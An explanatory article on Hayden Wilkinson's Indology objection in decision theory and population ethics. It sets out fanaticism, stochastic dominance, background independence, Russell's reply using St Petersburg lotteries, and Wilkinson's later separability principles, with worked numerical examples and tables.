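# The Indology objection: Hayden Wilkinson's argument against rejecting fanaticism

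## Fanaticism and the Egyptology objection

The Indology objection is an argument in ethics and decision theory about very small chances of very large goods. Hayden Wilkinson uses it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) against people who reject fanaticism, the thesis that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. Wilkinson argues that they must sometimes let uncertainty about a Bronze Age civilisation decide a present-day choice, even though they know that learning the facts, whatever they are, would reverse it. The objection is based on an older argument about ancient Egypt, which philosophers first used against a view about population.

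Wilkinson opens with a case called Dyson's Wager, in which you have $2,000 to give away and must decide which of two donations is better. A malaria charity would spend the money on bednets and prevent one death for certain. A research group would spend it on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could run human minds living blissful lives indefinitely. The underlying physics comes from Freeman Dyson. Suppose there is a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that your $2,000 leads to infinitely many blissful lives that would not otherwise exist.

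### What fanaticism claims

Decision theorists treat each donation as a lottery, meaning an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The bednet donation is a lottery with only one outcome. The standard way to rank lotteries is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, compares a charity that saves one life for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The risky charity will probably save nobody, but it ranks higher because its expected value is ten lives. Its expected value would still be ten lives if the chance fell to one in 10²⁶ and the number of lives it could save grew to 10²⁷.

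That calculation depends on what makes outcomes valuable. Wilkinson mostly assumes totalism, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the value in all lives that ever exist. Each further life of the same quality adds the same amount, without limit. Totalism and expected value together favour the positronium research at any probability above zero, even if the bednets saved a billion people. An averageist, who cares about the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, can also make a similar case if the hoped-for outcome is one blissful life of enormous length.

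Infinite prizes are not essential either. Wilkinson's definition uses two lotteries with finite values:

- Risky pays value V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise.
- Safe pays value v for certain.

Fanaticism is the claim that for every probability ε above zero and every finite v, there is some finite V large enough to make Risky better than Safe. For someone who maximises expected value, any V above v/ε is enough, so a one-in-a-million chance of more than a million lives is better than one life for certain. The 0 is a baseline on the value scale and doesn't have to represent an empty world. Every outcome could contain billions of happy people, as long as the differences in value between outcomes have the right proportions.

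Wilkinson points out in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024) that an agent can reject expected value and still be a fanatic. The agent may give each extra unit of value less and less weight when assessing risks, and will reach the same verdict provided the total weight has no upper limit. For example, if the agent weighs prizes by their square roots, the one-in-a-million chance needs a prize of more than a trillion lives to beat one sure life, whereas under expected value it needs more than a million.

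Many people find this unacceptable. Whoever takes Dyson's Wager will almost certainly let someone die and gain nothing, and several philosophers have treated such verdicts as grounds for rejecting any theory that implies them. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another, many respondents rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings only partly weaken the appeal to intuition. They show people neglecting chances that plainly matter, which someone can accept while still neglecting a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

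A better reason for hesitation is that refusing has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of risky choice has at least one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. Timid theories permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. In a case of theirs that Kosonen retells, you have a year to live and the devil offers you ten years instead, with probability 0.999 (otherwise you die at once). Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks favourable, but after about 50,000 of them your chance of surviving the day is below one in 10²¹.

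Those who reject fanaticism must at some point refuse to trade a good for a less likely but larger one. They usually do this in one of two ways. One is to bound utility, the scale used for weighing risks, so that ever larger goods approach a ceiling without passing it. A small enough chance of even the best prize is then worth less than a sure good. The other is to ignore tiny probabilities by treating any outcome less likely than some threshold as if it could not happen. D'Alembert and Buffon proposed versions of this in the eighteenth century.

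### Stochastic Dominance

Wilkinson argues against these views using Stochastic Dominance, a much weaker principle than expected value maximization. Defenders of these views already reject expected value maximization, so an argument that relied on it would not persuade them. Under Stochastic Dominance, one lottery is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level. It is better if it is also more likely to reach some level.

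In Wilkinson's paper, Lottery A pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, while Lottery B pays 2, 1 or 0, each with probability 1/3. The table lists them alongside Safe, which pays 1, and Risky, which has a one-in-a-million chance of paying ten million.

| Chance of getting at least | Lottery A | Lottery B | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 in a million |

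B has the better chance at both levels, so B is better. This doesn't depend on any view about risk, so even the most cautious agent can agree. Wilkinson argues that anyone who denies the principle would have to say that replacing an outcome with a better one can fail to improve a lottery, or that something besides the values and probabilities of outcomes matters.

Safe is far more likely than Risky to yield at least 1, but only Risky has any chance of yielding 2 or more, so the principle does not rank the two. Raising Risky's prize to a trillion does not change this, because Safe is still more likely to yield at least 1. A person can therefore accept the principle in full and still reject fanaticism.

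Fanaticism bears on Dyson's Wager, the choice between bednets that save one life for certain and an ε chance of infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism implies that, for some finite V, an ε chance of V blissful lives is better than saving one life for certain. The same chance of infinitely many blissful lives stochastically dominates that gamble, so it is also better than saving one life. Anyone who insists on the bednets must therefore reject fanaticism.

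### Egypt and the average

The Egyptology objection began as a criticism of averageism. Averageists have a reason to include the dead in their average. If only survivors counted, killing someone with below-average welfare would raise the average and so count as an improvement. Counting everyone who ever lives avoids this result, but it makes the average depend on the welfare of everyone in the past.

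Suppose 100 people exist, each with welfare 10, and a couple can have a child whose welfare would be 8. The birth would lower the average from 10 to about 9.98, so on this view it makes things worse. Now suppose 900 ancient Egyptians also lived, each with welfare 5. The average over all 1,000 people is 5.5, and the child raises it to about 5.502. The same birth now makes things better, although nothing about the child, the parents or anyone else alive has changed.

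In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan (1981) argued that it is hard to see why the number and welfare of people in the Stone Age should bear on whether to have a child now. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) credited McMahan and moved the example to Egypt, giving the objection its name with the conclusion that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

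An averageist might try to average only over people whose welfare we know about. In McMahan's counterexample, 10,000 people are alive at welfare 1, and we can add either 100,000 people at welfare 5 or 1,000 people at welfare 50. The average over the living and the newcomers is 4.64 with the large group and 5.45 with the small one, so on this view we should add the small group. Then somebody finds records of a million people from the recent past, all at welfare 1. Including them changes the averages to 1.36 and 1.05, so we should now add the large group instead.

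Averaging over only present and future people is no more plausible. Parfit imagines a future in which people in every nation have lives well worth living and the French have the best lives. On this view, it would be better if all the other nations died out, even if this made the French somewhat worse off.

Totalism has none of these problems. The extra child adds 8 to the total whether or not the Egyptians flourished, and Wilkinson counts this among the view's main attractions. Even if averageists accept the dependence on Egypt as strange but harmless, their view offers very little practical guidance, since nobody knows the average welfare of everyone who has ever lived.

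### Carrying the objection over to risk

A totalist can lose this advantage by adopting the wrong theory of risk. The principle at stake, Background Independence, is that adding the same known, unaffected outcome to two lotteries never changes their ranking. For a totalist, this means adding a fixed number b, such as the value of ancient Egypt, to every possible total in both lotteries.

Bounded utility can violate this principle. Suppose that a total value x has utility x/(x + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and that an agent choosing between a sure 10 and a 40% chance of 100 picks the option with the higher expected utility. With nothing in the background, the sure 10 has utility 10/20, or 0.500, and the gamble has expected utility 0.4 × 100/110, or 0.364, so the agent picks the sure 10. A bigger prize would not change this choice, because a 40% chance of any prize has expected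 utility below 0.4, and this limit is how bounded utility avoids fanaticism.

If we add 1,000 units of ancient value to every outcome, the sure option leads to a total of 1,010, with utility 0.99020. The gamble leads to 1,100 with probability 0.4 and to 1,000 with probability 0.6, so it now has the higher expected utility, 0.99046.

| Value of the unaffected past | Sure 10 | 40% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
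| 0 | 0.500 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.99020 | 0.99046 |

The margin in the last row is small only because both totals are already near the ceiling, but the ranking has still flipped. The agent should take the sure thing if the past is worth less than 10 units and the gamble if it is worth more. In *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, Harris attributes the problem to the ceiling on value, which makes it matter how close the world already is to that ceiling, and this depends partly on the remote past. In this example, the curve bends sharply between 0 and 100 but is almost straight between 1,000 and 1,100, so an agent with a rich past ranks these two options much as they would by expected value.

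The value of the past, including lives in ancient Egypt, also affects which chances the agent will reject however large the prize. On this curve, if the past is worth nothing, no prize can make a chance of 50% or less better than a sure 10 units. The cutoff drops to just under 1% if the past is worth 1,000 units, and to about one in 100,000 if it is worth a million.

Some utility functions with a ceiling satisfy Background Independence. If the utility of x is 1 − e^(−x/10), adding b to every outcome shrinks all the distances from the ceiling by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But this function has no floor, so it avoids fanaticism only about huge goods. A tiny chance of a bad enough outcome will still outweigh any sure loss. A function with both a ceiling and a floor must violate Background Independence in some cases.

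An agent can ignore tiny probabilities without letting what actually happened in Egypt affect their choice. Suppose they drop every outcome with a probability below one in a million, then maximise expected value over the rest. If events in Egypt add 1,000 to the value of each remaining outcome, the expected values of both options rise by 1,000 and the agent's choice stays the same. Wilkinson therefore needs a different argument against views of this kind, and the Indology objection supplies one based on the agent's uncertainty about the past.

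## Wilkinson's argument step by step

In section VI of *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson divides people who reject fanaticism by whether they accept Background Independence. Those who reject it face the severe Egyptology objection. Like the agent with the bounded curve above, they rank the same two options differently depending on how much value ancient Egypt contained.

People who keep Background Independence avoid that result, because once they know what Egypt was worth, the figure doesn't affect their ranking. But nobody knows the figure, and Wilkinson shows that their ranking can still depend on how uncertain they are about it. This is the milder Egyptology objection. They also face the Indology objection, because they can be sure that they would abandon their ranking if they learned the facts. Both objections rest on a result in Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) about what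 happens when the same uncertain quantity is part of two options.

### Adding an uncertain past

Anyone who rejects fanaticism must hold that, for some probability ε and some sure value v, Risky is no better than Safe, however large Risky's prize V is. Suppose they hold this when ε is 1% and v is one life. Few people would give up a 1% chance of saving millions to save one person for certain, but a probability this large makes the arithmetic easier. Let V be 1,000 lives.

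Let B be the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which the agent doesn't know and can't affect. A totalist judges an outcome by all the value in it, so B has to be included, and the full options are Safe + B and Risky + B. Tarsney compares this to a young person choosing a fund for her retirement savings. If she cares about her total wealth at retirement, she has to consider the uncertain value of her other assets as well as the fund.

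Stochastic Dominance compares their chances of reaching each level of total value, u. If B is at least u by itself, both options reach u. They can differ only when B falls short:

- Safe + B still reaches u if B falls short by no more than v. The chance of this is P(u − v ≤ B < u).
- Risky + B still reaches u if B falls short by no more than V and the gamble pays. The chance of this is ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u).

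Risky + B therefore stochastically dominates Safe + B if, for every u,

ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u) ≥ P(u − v ≤ B < u),

and the left side is strictly larger for some u.

Wilkinson's printed version of this step contains two slips. It treats Risky + B as reaching u whenever the gamble succeeds, which would be true only if V were unlimited. One passage also swaps the two lotteries, wrongly presenting Safe + B as the better one. Neither slip damages the argument, since a large enough finite V is sufficient.

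Whether the inequality holds depends on B. Wilkinson uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. If it is centred on 0 with a scale of 100, half the probability lies between −100 and 100, but B still has a 6% chance of being more than 1,000 units from zero. The table compares the two options at four levels. The last two columns give the two sides of the inequality, in percentage points.

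| Level u | Chance that Risky + B reaches u | Chance that Safe + B reaches u | Added by Risky's prize | Added by the sure life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 96.84% | 96.83% | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| −60 | 67.50% | 67.44% | 0.298 | 0.233 |
| 0 | 50.47% | 50.32% | 0.468 | 0.318 |
| 1,000 | 3.64% | 3.18% | 0.468 | 0.003 |

Risky + B is ahead in every row, and the same is true at every other level. The sure life affects whether the total reaches u only if B lands within one unit below u. Risky's prize has only a 1% chance of arriving, but it can make the difference if B lands anywhere within 1,000 units below u. If B were equally likely to land anywhere, Risky's prize would therefore add ten times as much probability of reaching u as the sure life. The Cauchy curve has a peak, which reduces this advantage at levels just below zero, where the one-unit range is close to the peak and most of the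 1,000-unit range is in the tail. The advantage is smallest at around −50, where Risky's prize still adds about 1.27 times as much probability as the sure life.

The same reasoning works for much smaller probabilities. Risky's one-in-a-million chance of ten million does not dominate a sure 1 when nothing else is at stake, but it does if B is a Cauchy distribution with a scale of a million.

The factor of ten in the example is also the ratio of the two expected values, since Risky saves ten lives on average and Safe saves one. The connection with expected value extends beyond this example. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) proved that whenever one gamble has a higher finite expected value than another, some independent background makes the first stochastically dominate the second. Tarsney notes that no background can do this for a gamble with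 a lower expected value. So someone who accepts only Stochastic Dominance, and not expected value maximisation, can still have to choose the gamble with the higher expected value.

An agent might try to resist by leaving B out and comparing Risky and Safe directly, since Egypt is the same whichever option they choose. But if they then chose Safe, they would be choosing a lower chance of reaching every level of total value. A totalist cares only about total value, so it is hard to see what could justify that choice.

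This leads to the milder Egyptology objection. If the agent knows that Egypt was worth 0, or any other fixed amount, Risky is no better than Safe, but if their uncertainty about Egypt has the shape of B, Risky is better. Wilkinson concedes that this is perhaps less damaging than the severe version, because an agent may know enough about Egypt to rule out the distributions that cause the problem. Still, he considers it absurd enough to justify accepting fanaticism instead.

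### What the background must be like

The argument requires that B have no worst case. Suppose that Egypt could not have been worth less than −5,000. Safe + B would then be certain to reach at least −4,999, but Risky + B might not, since the gamble could fail when B was at or very near its minimum. Risky + B would therefore not dominate Safe + B, however much better it did at other levels. For a totalist, having no worst case means that there is no limit to how much suffering the past might contain. The argument does not require that there be no limit to how good the past might have been.

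The probability of very bad values must also fall off slowly. A normal distribution's tails are too thin, even though it has no worst case. If B were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, Safe + B would have the better chance of being at least −300, at 99.869% against 99.866%. When a normally distributed B falls below −300, it is usually only just below, so one extra life is unusually often enough to bring the total up to −300. A wider normal distribution has the same problem at lower values.

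The background's tails need not be as heavy as the Cauchy's. Tarsney shows that a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, can be enough. Pomatto and colleagues even use backgrounds that are almost entirely normal. In one of their examples, a person can accept or refuse an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. Accepting stochastically dominates refusing if the person's other finances follow a mixture of two distributions, with 99% weight on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500 and 1% on a distribution with heavier tails.

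B must also be wide enough for the gamble in question. Wilkinson says that any Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least v/ε will work. That threshold is 100 in the example, and 10¹⁰⁰ lives when one sure life is weighed against a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰. A narrower distribution may still work, but with a scale of 100, no prize can make a chance below about 0.7% dominate one sure life.

Tarsney illustrates the same limit with a Laplace background that has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero. An agent can either do nothing or perform an act that has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two people. The act has the higher expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the act could save 2,000 people instead of two, it would have the higher expected value at any chance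 above 0.025%, but it would dominate only above about 0.3%. This suits Tarsney, who wants a theory that permits people to turn down extreme long shots. Wilkinson can choose a wider B for each smaller ε, since he needs only that such uncertainty is possible, not that anyone is actually this uncertain about the past.

Finally, B must be independent of both options. The derivation multiplied ε by the probability that B lands in a certain range, which is valid only if the gamble is equally likely to win whatever B is. Independence matters even more in the next step, where the agent learns the value of B. Suppose B were 1 if the gamble was going to win and 0 if it wasn't. An agent who learned that B was 1 would then know that Risky was about to win 1,000 lives, and would have an ordinary reason to prefer it. Wilkinson needs a case where learning about the past leaves the chance of winning at exactly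 ε.

### The Indus Valley

The Indology objection moves the example from Egypt to the Indus Valley Civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. It covered a larger area than either ancient Egypt or Mesopotamia and rivalled them in population, technology and urban infrastructure. Historians know less about it, partly because archaeologists began excavating its main sites much later. Wilkinson chooses it because so much about it remains to be discovered.

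Let B now stand for the value of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, and suppose the agent is certain about the rest of the past. Wilkinson imagines that, with enough years of research, the agent could learn the exact value of B, which we can call b. They would then choose between Safe + b and Risky + b. If b were −60, for example, Safe would give a total of −59, while Risky would give 940 with probability 1% and −60 otherwise.

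Under Background Independence, adding the same amount to every outcome, whether −60, 1,000 or any other number, cannot change the ranking of Safe and Risky. The agent started out believing that Risky was no better than Safe, so they can know before doing any research that they will still believe this afterwards, whatever the research reveals.

Yet the agent cannot adopt that verdict before the research, when their options are Safe + B and Risky + B, because Stochastic Dominance implies that Risky + B is strictly better. Suppose that the archaeologists have finished their work and sealed the value of b in an envelope on the agent's desk. The agent knows that once they read it, they must withdraw the judgement that Risky is better, and must reverse it if they think a sure life is better than the 1% chance. But they must still rank Risky higher until they open the envelope.

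The two verdicts can differ because the research changes which levels of value the sure life affects. Once the agent knows b, they know that Safe guarantees a total of b + 1, which Risky has only a 1% chance of reaching. Before they know b, they don't know at which level Safe has this advantage. The sure life makes the difference in reaching any particular level only if B falls just short of it, which is unlikely when B is widely spread.

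Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, identifies the principle that this pattern violates and calls it Negative Reflection. It concerns two options, X and Y, and a question Q. If X is not better than Y given any possible answer to Q, then X is not better than Y before the answer is known. Here the question is what the Indus Valley was worth, X is Risky and Y is Safe. Russell describes the principle as a "no regret" principle. An agent who violates it can choose the better option, do the research, and find that the option wasn't better after all, no matter what the research showed. (Russell also proves that the premises of Wilkinson's argument are inconsistent with one another, a problem that Wilkinson later tried to repair.)

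A Cauchy distribution is continuous, so each exact value of b has probability zero, and conditional judgements about events with probability zero are notoriously awkward. Russell avoids this difficulty by using a background with discrete values, each with positive probability. In the example, B could take only whole-number values, with probabilities that halve for every 250 units from zero. Risky + B would still dominate Safe + B, and the agent could really receive every possible answer.

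Wilkinson compares his reasoning to Bas van Fraassen's principle about belief, which is also called Reflection. If you know you would assign a hypothesis a probability of 30% whether you learned that some claim was true or false, you should assign it 30% now. Someone who assigned it 60% until they heard the answer would be failing to use something they already knew. The agent in the Indus Valley case makes a similar mistake about which option is better.

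For this reason Wilkinson calls the agent's position "deeply irrational" and considers it far more absurd than fanaticism, and more absurd than what either Egyptology objection describes. An agent who faces only the milder Egyptology objection is sensitive to something that seems irrelevant, but might defend their verdict as the best they can reach with their current evidence. This defence is much weaker in the Indology case, because the agent already knows what better evidence would lead them to conclude. The case against fanaticism relies heavily on intuitions about tiny probabilities, which Wilkinson has already argued are unreliable. The complaint about the sealed envelope doesn't depend on those intuitions, so someone could accept it without a view on what a one-in-a-million chance is worth.

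The objection applies to averageists as well as totalists. In Wilkinson's version for averageists, everyone in the world will receive an identical gift, whatever the agent chooses. The gift will raise average welfare by an unknown amount, and the agent's uncertainty about that amount has the same shape as B. The agent must then rank the risky option above the safe one while the gift is unopened, knowing that they would not do so if they looked inside.

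Wilkinson adds that rejecting fanaticism may not let people avoid the choices they find objectionable. The agent in the example refused to give up one sure life for a 1% chance of any number of lives. But if they are uncertain in the right way about the Indus Valley, they must take the gamble anyway unless they deny Stochastic Dominance.

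## Russell's objection and Wilkinson's repair

Wilkinson objects that people who reject fanaticism must violate Negative Reflection. Russell proves that fanatics must violate it too if they accept Stochastic Dominance. Russell begins by generalizing Wilkinson's argument so that it doesn't depend on totalism. He divides each outcome into a near part, which the agent can affect, and a far part, such as the ancient Indus Valley, which the agent can't. Instead of adding up value across the two parts, he assumes Compensation, the principle that a gain or loss in one part can always be offset by some change in the other. If the agent saves a life today, for example, some worse history of the Indus Valley would leave the world exactly as good as before. This gives him an endless series of possible histories, each better than the last by the value of one life. Spreading probability widely enough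 over the series produces a background B of the kind Wilkinson's argument requires.

Russell's Theorem 5 is that Stochastic Dominance, Negative Reflection, Background Independence and Compensation together imply Fanaticism. Stochastic Dominance implies that Risky + B is better than Safe + B. Negative Reflection then implies that Risky + b is better than Safe + b for at least one value b, and it follows from Background Independence that Risky is better than Safe.

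He proves in Theorem 6 that the first two of these premises, Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection, imply that Fanaticism is false. The four premises are therefore inconsistent, so no argument that uses them all can be sound.

### Two St Petersburg lotteries

To prove Theorem 6, Russell supposes that Fanaticism is true and uses it to build a St Petersburg lottery that is better than any of its prizes. Fanaticism implies that for any first prize, there is a second so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/8 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. The lottery gives a 1/2 chance of the first prize, a 1/4 chance of the second, a 1/8 chance of the third, and so on without end. Since the lottery is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of the second prize alone, it is better than the first prize, and the same reasoning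 shows that it is better than every other prize.

For someone who maximises expected value, the prizes only need to double. In lottery X, a coin is flipped until it lands heads. X saves 2 lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds one life to the expected value, so the total has no limit. Lottery Y has its own coin and always saves one life more than X would for the same number of flips.

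| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X saves | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Y saves | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | … |

Y stochastically dominates X, so Y is better. But suppose the agent learns that Y's coin took ten flips, so Y saves 1,025 lives. X's coin is still unflipped. The first 1,026 possible results of X alone have an expected value of 1,026 lives, so X is better than saving 1,025 lives for certain. The same reasoning works for every other outcome of Y, since all of them are finite. The agent therefore ranks Y above X beforehand, even though X would be better than Y whatever the agent learned about Y's outcome.

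Fanatics thus face a sealed-envelope problem too. If the envelope contains Y's result, they know they will want to exchange that result for X as soon as they read it, whatever it is. Beckstead and Thomas describe the same oddity with two identical St Petersburg lotteries. A fanatic who starts with Y would even pay a small fee to exchange its result for X, and would end up with X minus the fee, although Y was better than X before its result was known.

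### What the violation proves

If we accept Stochastic Dominance, Background Independence and Compensation, then people who reject fanaticism violate Negative Reflection in the Indus Valley case, and fanatics violate it when they compare X and Y. If both sides violate it, the violation can't be a reason to prefer fanaticism.

A fanatic might reply that lotteries with endlessly growing prizes are too strange to count, but Wilkinson's own argument needs a background with infinitely many possible values and no worst case. Still, a suitable B can have a finite expected value, whereas X and Y can't. An agent who maximises expected value never violates Negative Reflection among lotteries with finite expected values, because each lottery's expected value is the average of its expected values given the possible answers. If Negative Reflection applied only to such lotteries, it would count only against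 those who reject fanaticism. But that restriction needs a reason, and Wilkinson's complaint about the sealed envelope applies equally to the fanatic who is about to read Y's result.

Opponents of fanaticism can keep both Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection by giving up Background Independence or Compensation, as views with bounded utility do. Fanatics can't keep both this way, because Theorem 6 uses neither of those premises.

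Russell thinks there is much to be said for reflection principles, and he defends a closely related one, Positive Reflection, by appealing to the value of information. It says that if X is at least as good as Y given every possible answer to some question, then X is at least as good as Y before you learn the answer. Suppose you can take a gamble, leave it, or wait for some free information and then take it only if taking it looks at least as good as leaving it. Waiting should be at least as good as leaving the gamble now. But suppose Positive Reflection fails, so that taking the gamble is at least as good as leaving it given every answer, but not beforehand. You would then take the gamble whatever you learned, so waiting would amount to taking it and would not be at least as good as leaving it. The X and Y case shows that fanatics who accept Stochastic Dominance violate Positive Reflection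 too.

### A hike, a show and a sticker

Russell's lesser objection requires only one coin toss. Many philosophers think some goods are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. Russell's example is a choice between a three-day wilderness hike and a moving one-person show. If they were equally good, adding a free sticker to the hike would make it better than the show, but it doesn't seem to. The objection involves three lotteries.

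| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hike | Show |
| Sweetened | Hike and sticker | Show |
| Reversed | Show | Hike |

Sweetened is better than Plain, and Plain and Reversed give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. By Stochastic Dominance, Sweetened is better than Reversed. But if the coin lands heads, Sweetened gives the hike and a sticker while Reversed gives the show, and neither is better. If it lands tails, Sweetened gives the show while Reversed gives the hike, and again neither is better. So Negative Reflection implies that Sweetened is not better than Reversed, which contradicts the conclusion from Stochastic Dominance.

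So anyone who believes in incomparable goods and accepts Stochastic Dominance must reject Negative Reflection, whatever they think about tiny probabilities. Russell considers this less serious because he prefers to deny that any outcomes are incomparable. A totalist, who ranks outcomes by a single total, can agree. But it is harder to be confident that all lotteries are comparable. Russell cites a proof by Luc Lauwers that, if utility has no limit, nobody can explicitly construct a complete ranking of lotteries that satisfies a standard independence axiom.

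### Why unrestricted separability fails

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson gives up the general reflection principle and returns to the idea behind the Egyptology objection, that events we can't affect shouldn't alter our ranking of the options. The simplest principle of this kind is unrestricted separability, under which adding any third lottery to both options never changes their ranking. Background Independence covers only the special case where the added lottery has a known outcome.

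Beckstead and Thomas give an argument from unrestricted separability to fanaticism. Compare a 98% chance of creating a million lives with a 1% chance of creating one life, where the two chances depend on different events. The first option is clearly better. Now suppose one further life exists in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the first option succeeds. The first option now leads to 1,000,001 lives with probability 98%, and the second leads to one life with probability 99%. If separability holds, the distant life can't change the ranking, so it is worth giving up one percentage point of probability to get 1,000,001 lives instead of one. Repeated trades of this kind, like the devil's offers, lead from one sure life to a tiny chance of an enormous number of lives.

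Unrestricted separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. Lottery H pays a St Petersburg prize on heads and nothing on tails, while lottery T pays the prize on tails and nothing on heads. H and T are equally good, since they give the same prizes with the same probabilities. Adding H to each gives H + H, which pays double the prize on heads and nothing on tails, and T + H, which pays a single prize either way. The table lists the possible totals from smallest to largest.

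| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H + H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T + H | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

T + H is better by Stochastic Dominance, so adding the same lottery to two equally good options makes one better than the other. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved the underlying result in 2009, and Zachary Goodsell applied it to population ethics in 2021.

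One way to avoid the contradiction is to allow only backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes. This is enough for the argument about the distant galaxy, but Russell suspects that any reason to accept the restricted principle is also a reason to accept the unrestricted one. Wilkinson agrees, and adds that the restriction would make present choices depend on whether Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg lottery. Even for someone who knew that ancient Egypt was worth between 0 and 1,000 units, there would be infinitely many possible values, so the restricted principle wouldn't apply.

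### Separability for Independent Options

Wilkinson proposes a different restriction. Under Separability for Independent Options, adding a background lottery to both options never changes their ranking if the background is statistically independent of both. H isn't independent of itself or of T, so the contradiction above doesn't arise.

The principle leads to fanaticism. If Risky's prize is large enough, a suitable independent background B makes Risky + B dominate Safe + B, as in the Cauchy example. By the principle, adding B doesn't change the ranking, so Risky is better than Safe. The agent never has to consider what they would think after learning the value of B, so this argument uses no general reflection principle.

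Wilkinson writes that, as far as he can tell, the principle is compatible with Stochastic Dominance and Fanaticism. A simple ranking confirms this by satisfying all three. It counts X as at least as good as Y whenever some independent background makes X at least as likely as Y to reach every level of total value. Pomatto and colleagues point out that adding independent noise to both options preserves dominance. Two backgrounds therefore can't rank the options in opposite orders, because adding both backgrounds would make each option dominate the other.

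Still, the principle's consistency is not a reason to believe it. Wilkinson suggests that we should preserve as much of our intuition about Egypt as we can without giving up Stochastic Dominance or transitivity, and that this may be justification enough. But this only keeps whatever part of the intuition avoids contradiction, and opponents can reason in the same way. They can treat the rejection of fanaticism as another firm judgement and keep only as much separability as it allows. Russell responds to such restrictions by arguing that once separability has failed in general, we should also trust our intuitions about particular cases less.

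### The cost to risk aversion

Another possible defence appeals to risk. Suppose H* yields 1 on heads and T* yields 1 on tails, and each yields nothing otherwise. Adding H* to itself gives 2 or nothing, while adding it to T* guarantees 1. A cautious agent might reasonably prefer the guaranteed 1, which would explain why separability fails when the background is correlated with the options.

Wilkinson rejects this defence because his principle leaves almost no room for caution. Given Pomatto and colleagues' theorem, it requires us to prefer whichever option has the higher finite expected value, so an even chance of saving 2,001 lives must be better than saving 1,000 for certain. The main exception is some cases of equal expected value, where an agent might still prefer saving 1,000 for certain to an even chance of saving 2,000.

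This is hard to accept, and some fanatics would have to accept it too. An agent who values prizes by their square roots is a fanatic, but prefers the sure 1,000 lives to the even chance of 2,001. Anyone who thinks such caution is permissible has a reason, independent of tiny probabilities, to reject Wilkinson's principle.

A better explanation of why independence matters comes from Stochastic Dominance, under which the ranking of two lotteries depends only on how likely each is to reach each level of value. When an option and its background are independent, the probabilities for their total value follow from the probabilities for each separately. This fails when they are correlated, which is why H and T can be equally good even though H + H and T + H are not. So Wilkinson has a principled reason to exclude correlated backgrounds. He still needs a reason to think that separability holds for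 independent backgrounds, since the square-root agent accepts Stochastic Dominance but denies that it does.

### A narrower sure-thing principle

Wilkinson looks for that reason in the Sure Thing Principle. The strong version he considers says that if X is at least as good as Y given every answer to a question, X is at least as good overall, and if X is also better given some answer, X is better overall. Together with Background Independence, this would support his principle, but it conflicts with fanaticism for the same reason that Negative Reflection does. Given any result of one of two independent St Petersburg lotteries, the other lottery is better. A weaker version, limited to questions with finitely many answers, is consistent with fanaticism but doesn't apply to a background with infinitely many possible values.

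Wilkinson's final proposal is the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle". It applies only when every answer the agent might learn leaves the same pair of options, apart from a constant added to all their values. If one option is at least as good as the other given each answer, it is at least as good overall. The Indus Valley case meets this condition because learning the valley's value b always leaves a choice between Safe + b and Risky + b. The St Petersburg case doesn't, because the agent compares an unplayed lottery with 3 lives given one answer and the same lottery with 5 lives given another. Adding 2 to both options in the first pair would turn 3 lives into 5, but it would also change the lottery.

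Wilkinson argues that the answers in the Indus Valley case do not differ in any way that matters, since betterness depends on differences in value, and shifting every value by the same amount does not change those differences. He accepts that some readers will disagree. His argument supports the restriction, and it should appeal to anyone who already accepts Background Independence. But people with bounded utility can accept the narrower principle and still reject fanaticism, because they deny that such shifts are irrelevant.

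The new principle is also a weaker basis for criticism than the old one. Wilkinson can no longer call resisting a conclusion that every answer would support irrational in general, since fanatics do this too. He must say it is irrational only when every answer would leave the agent with the same choice.

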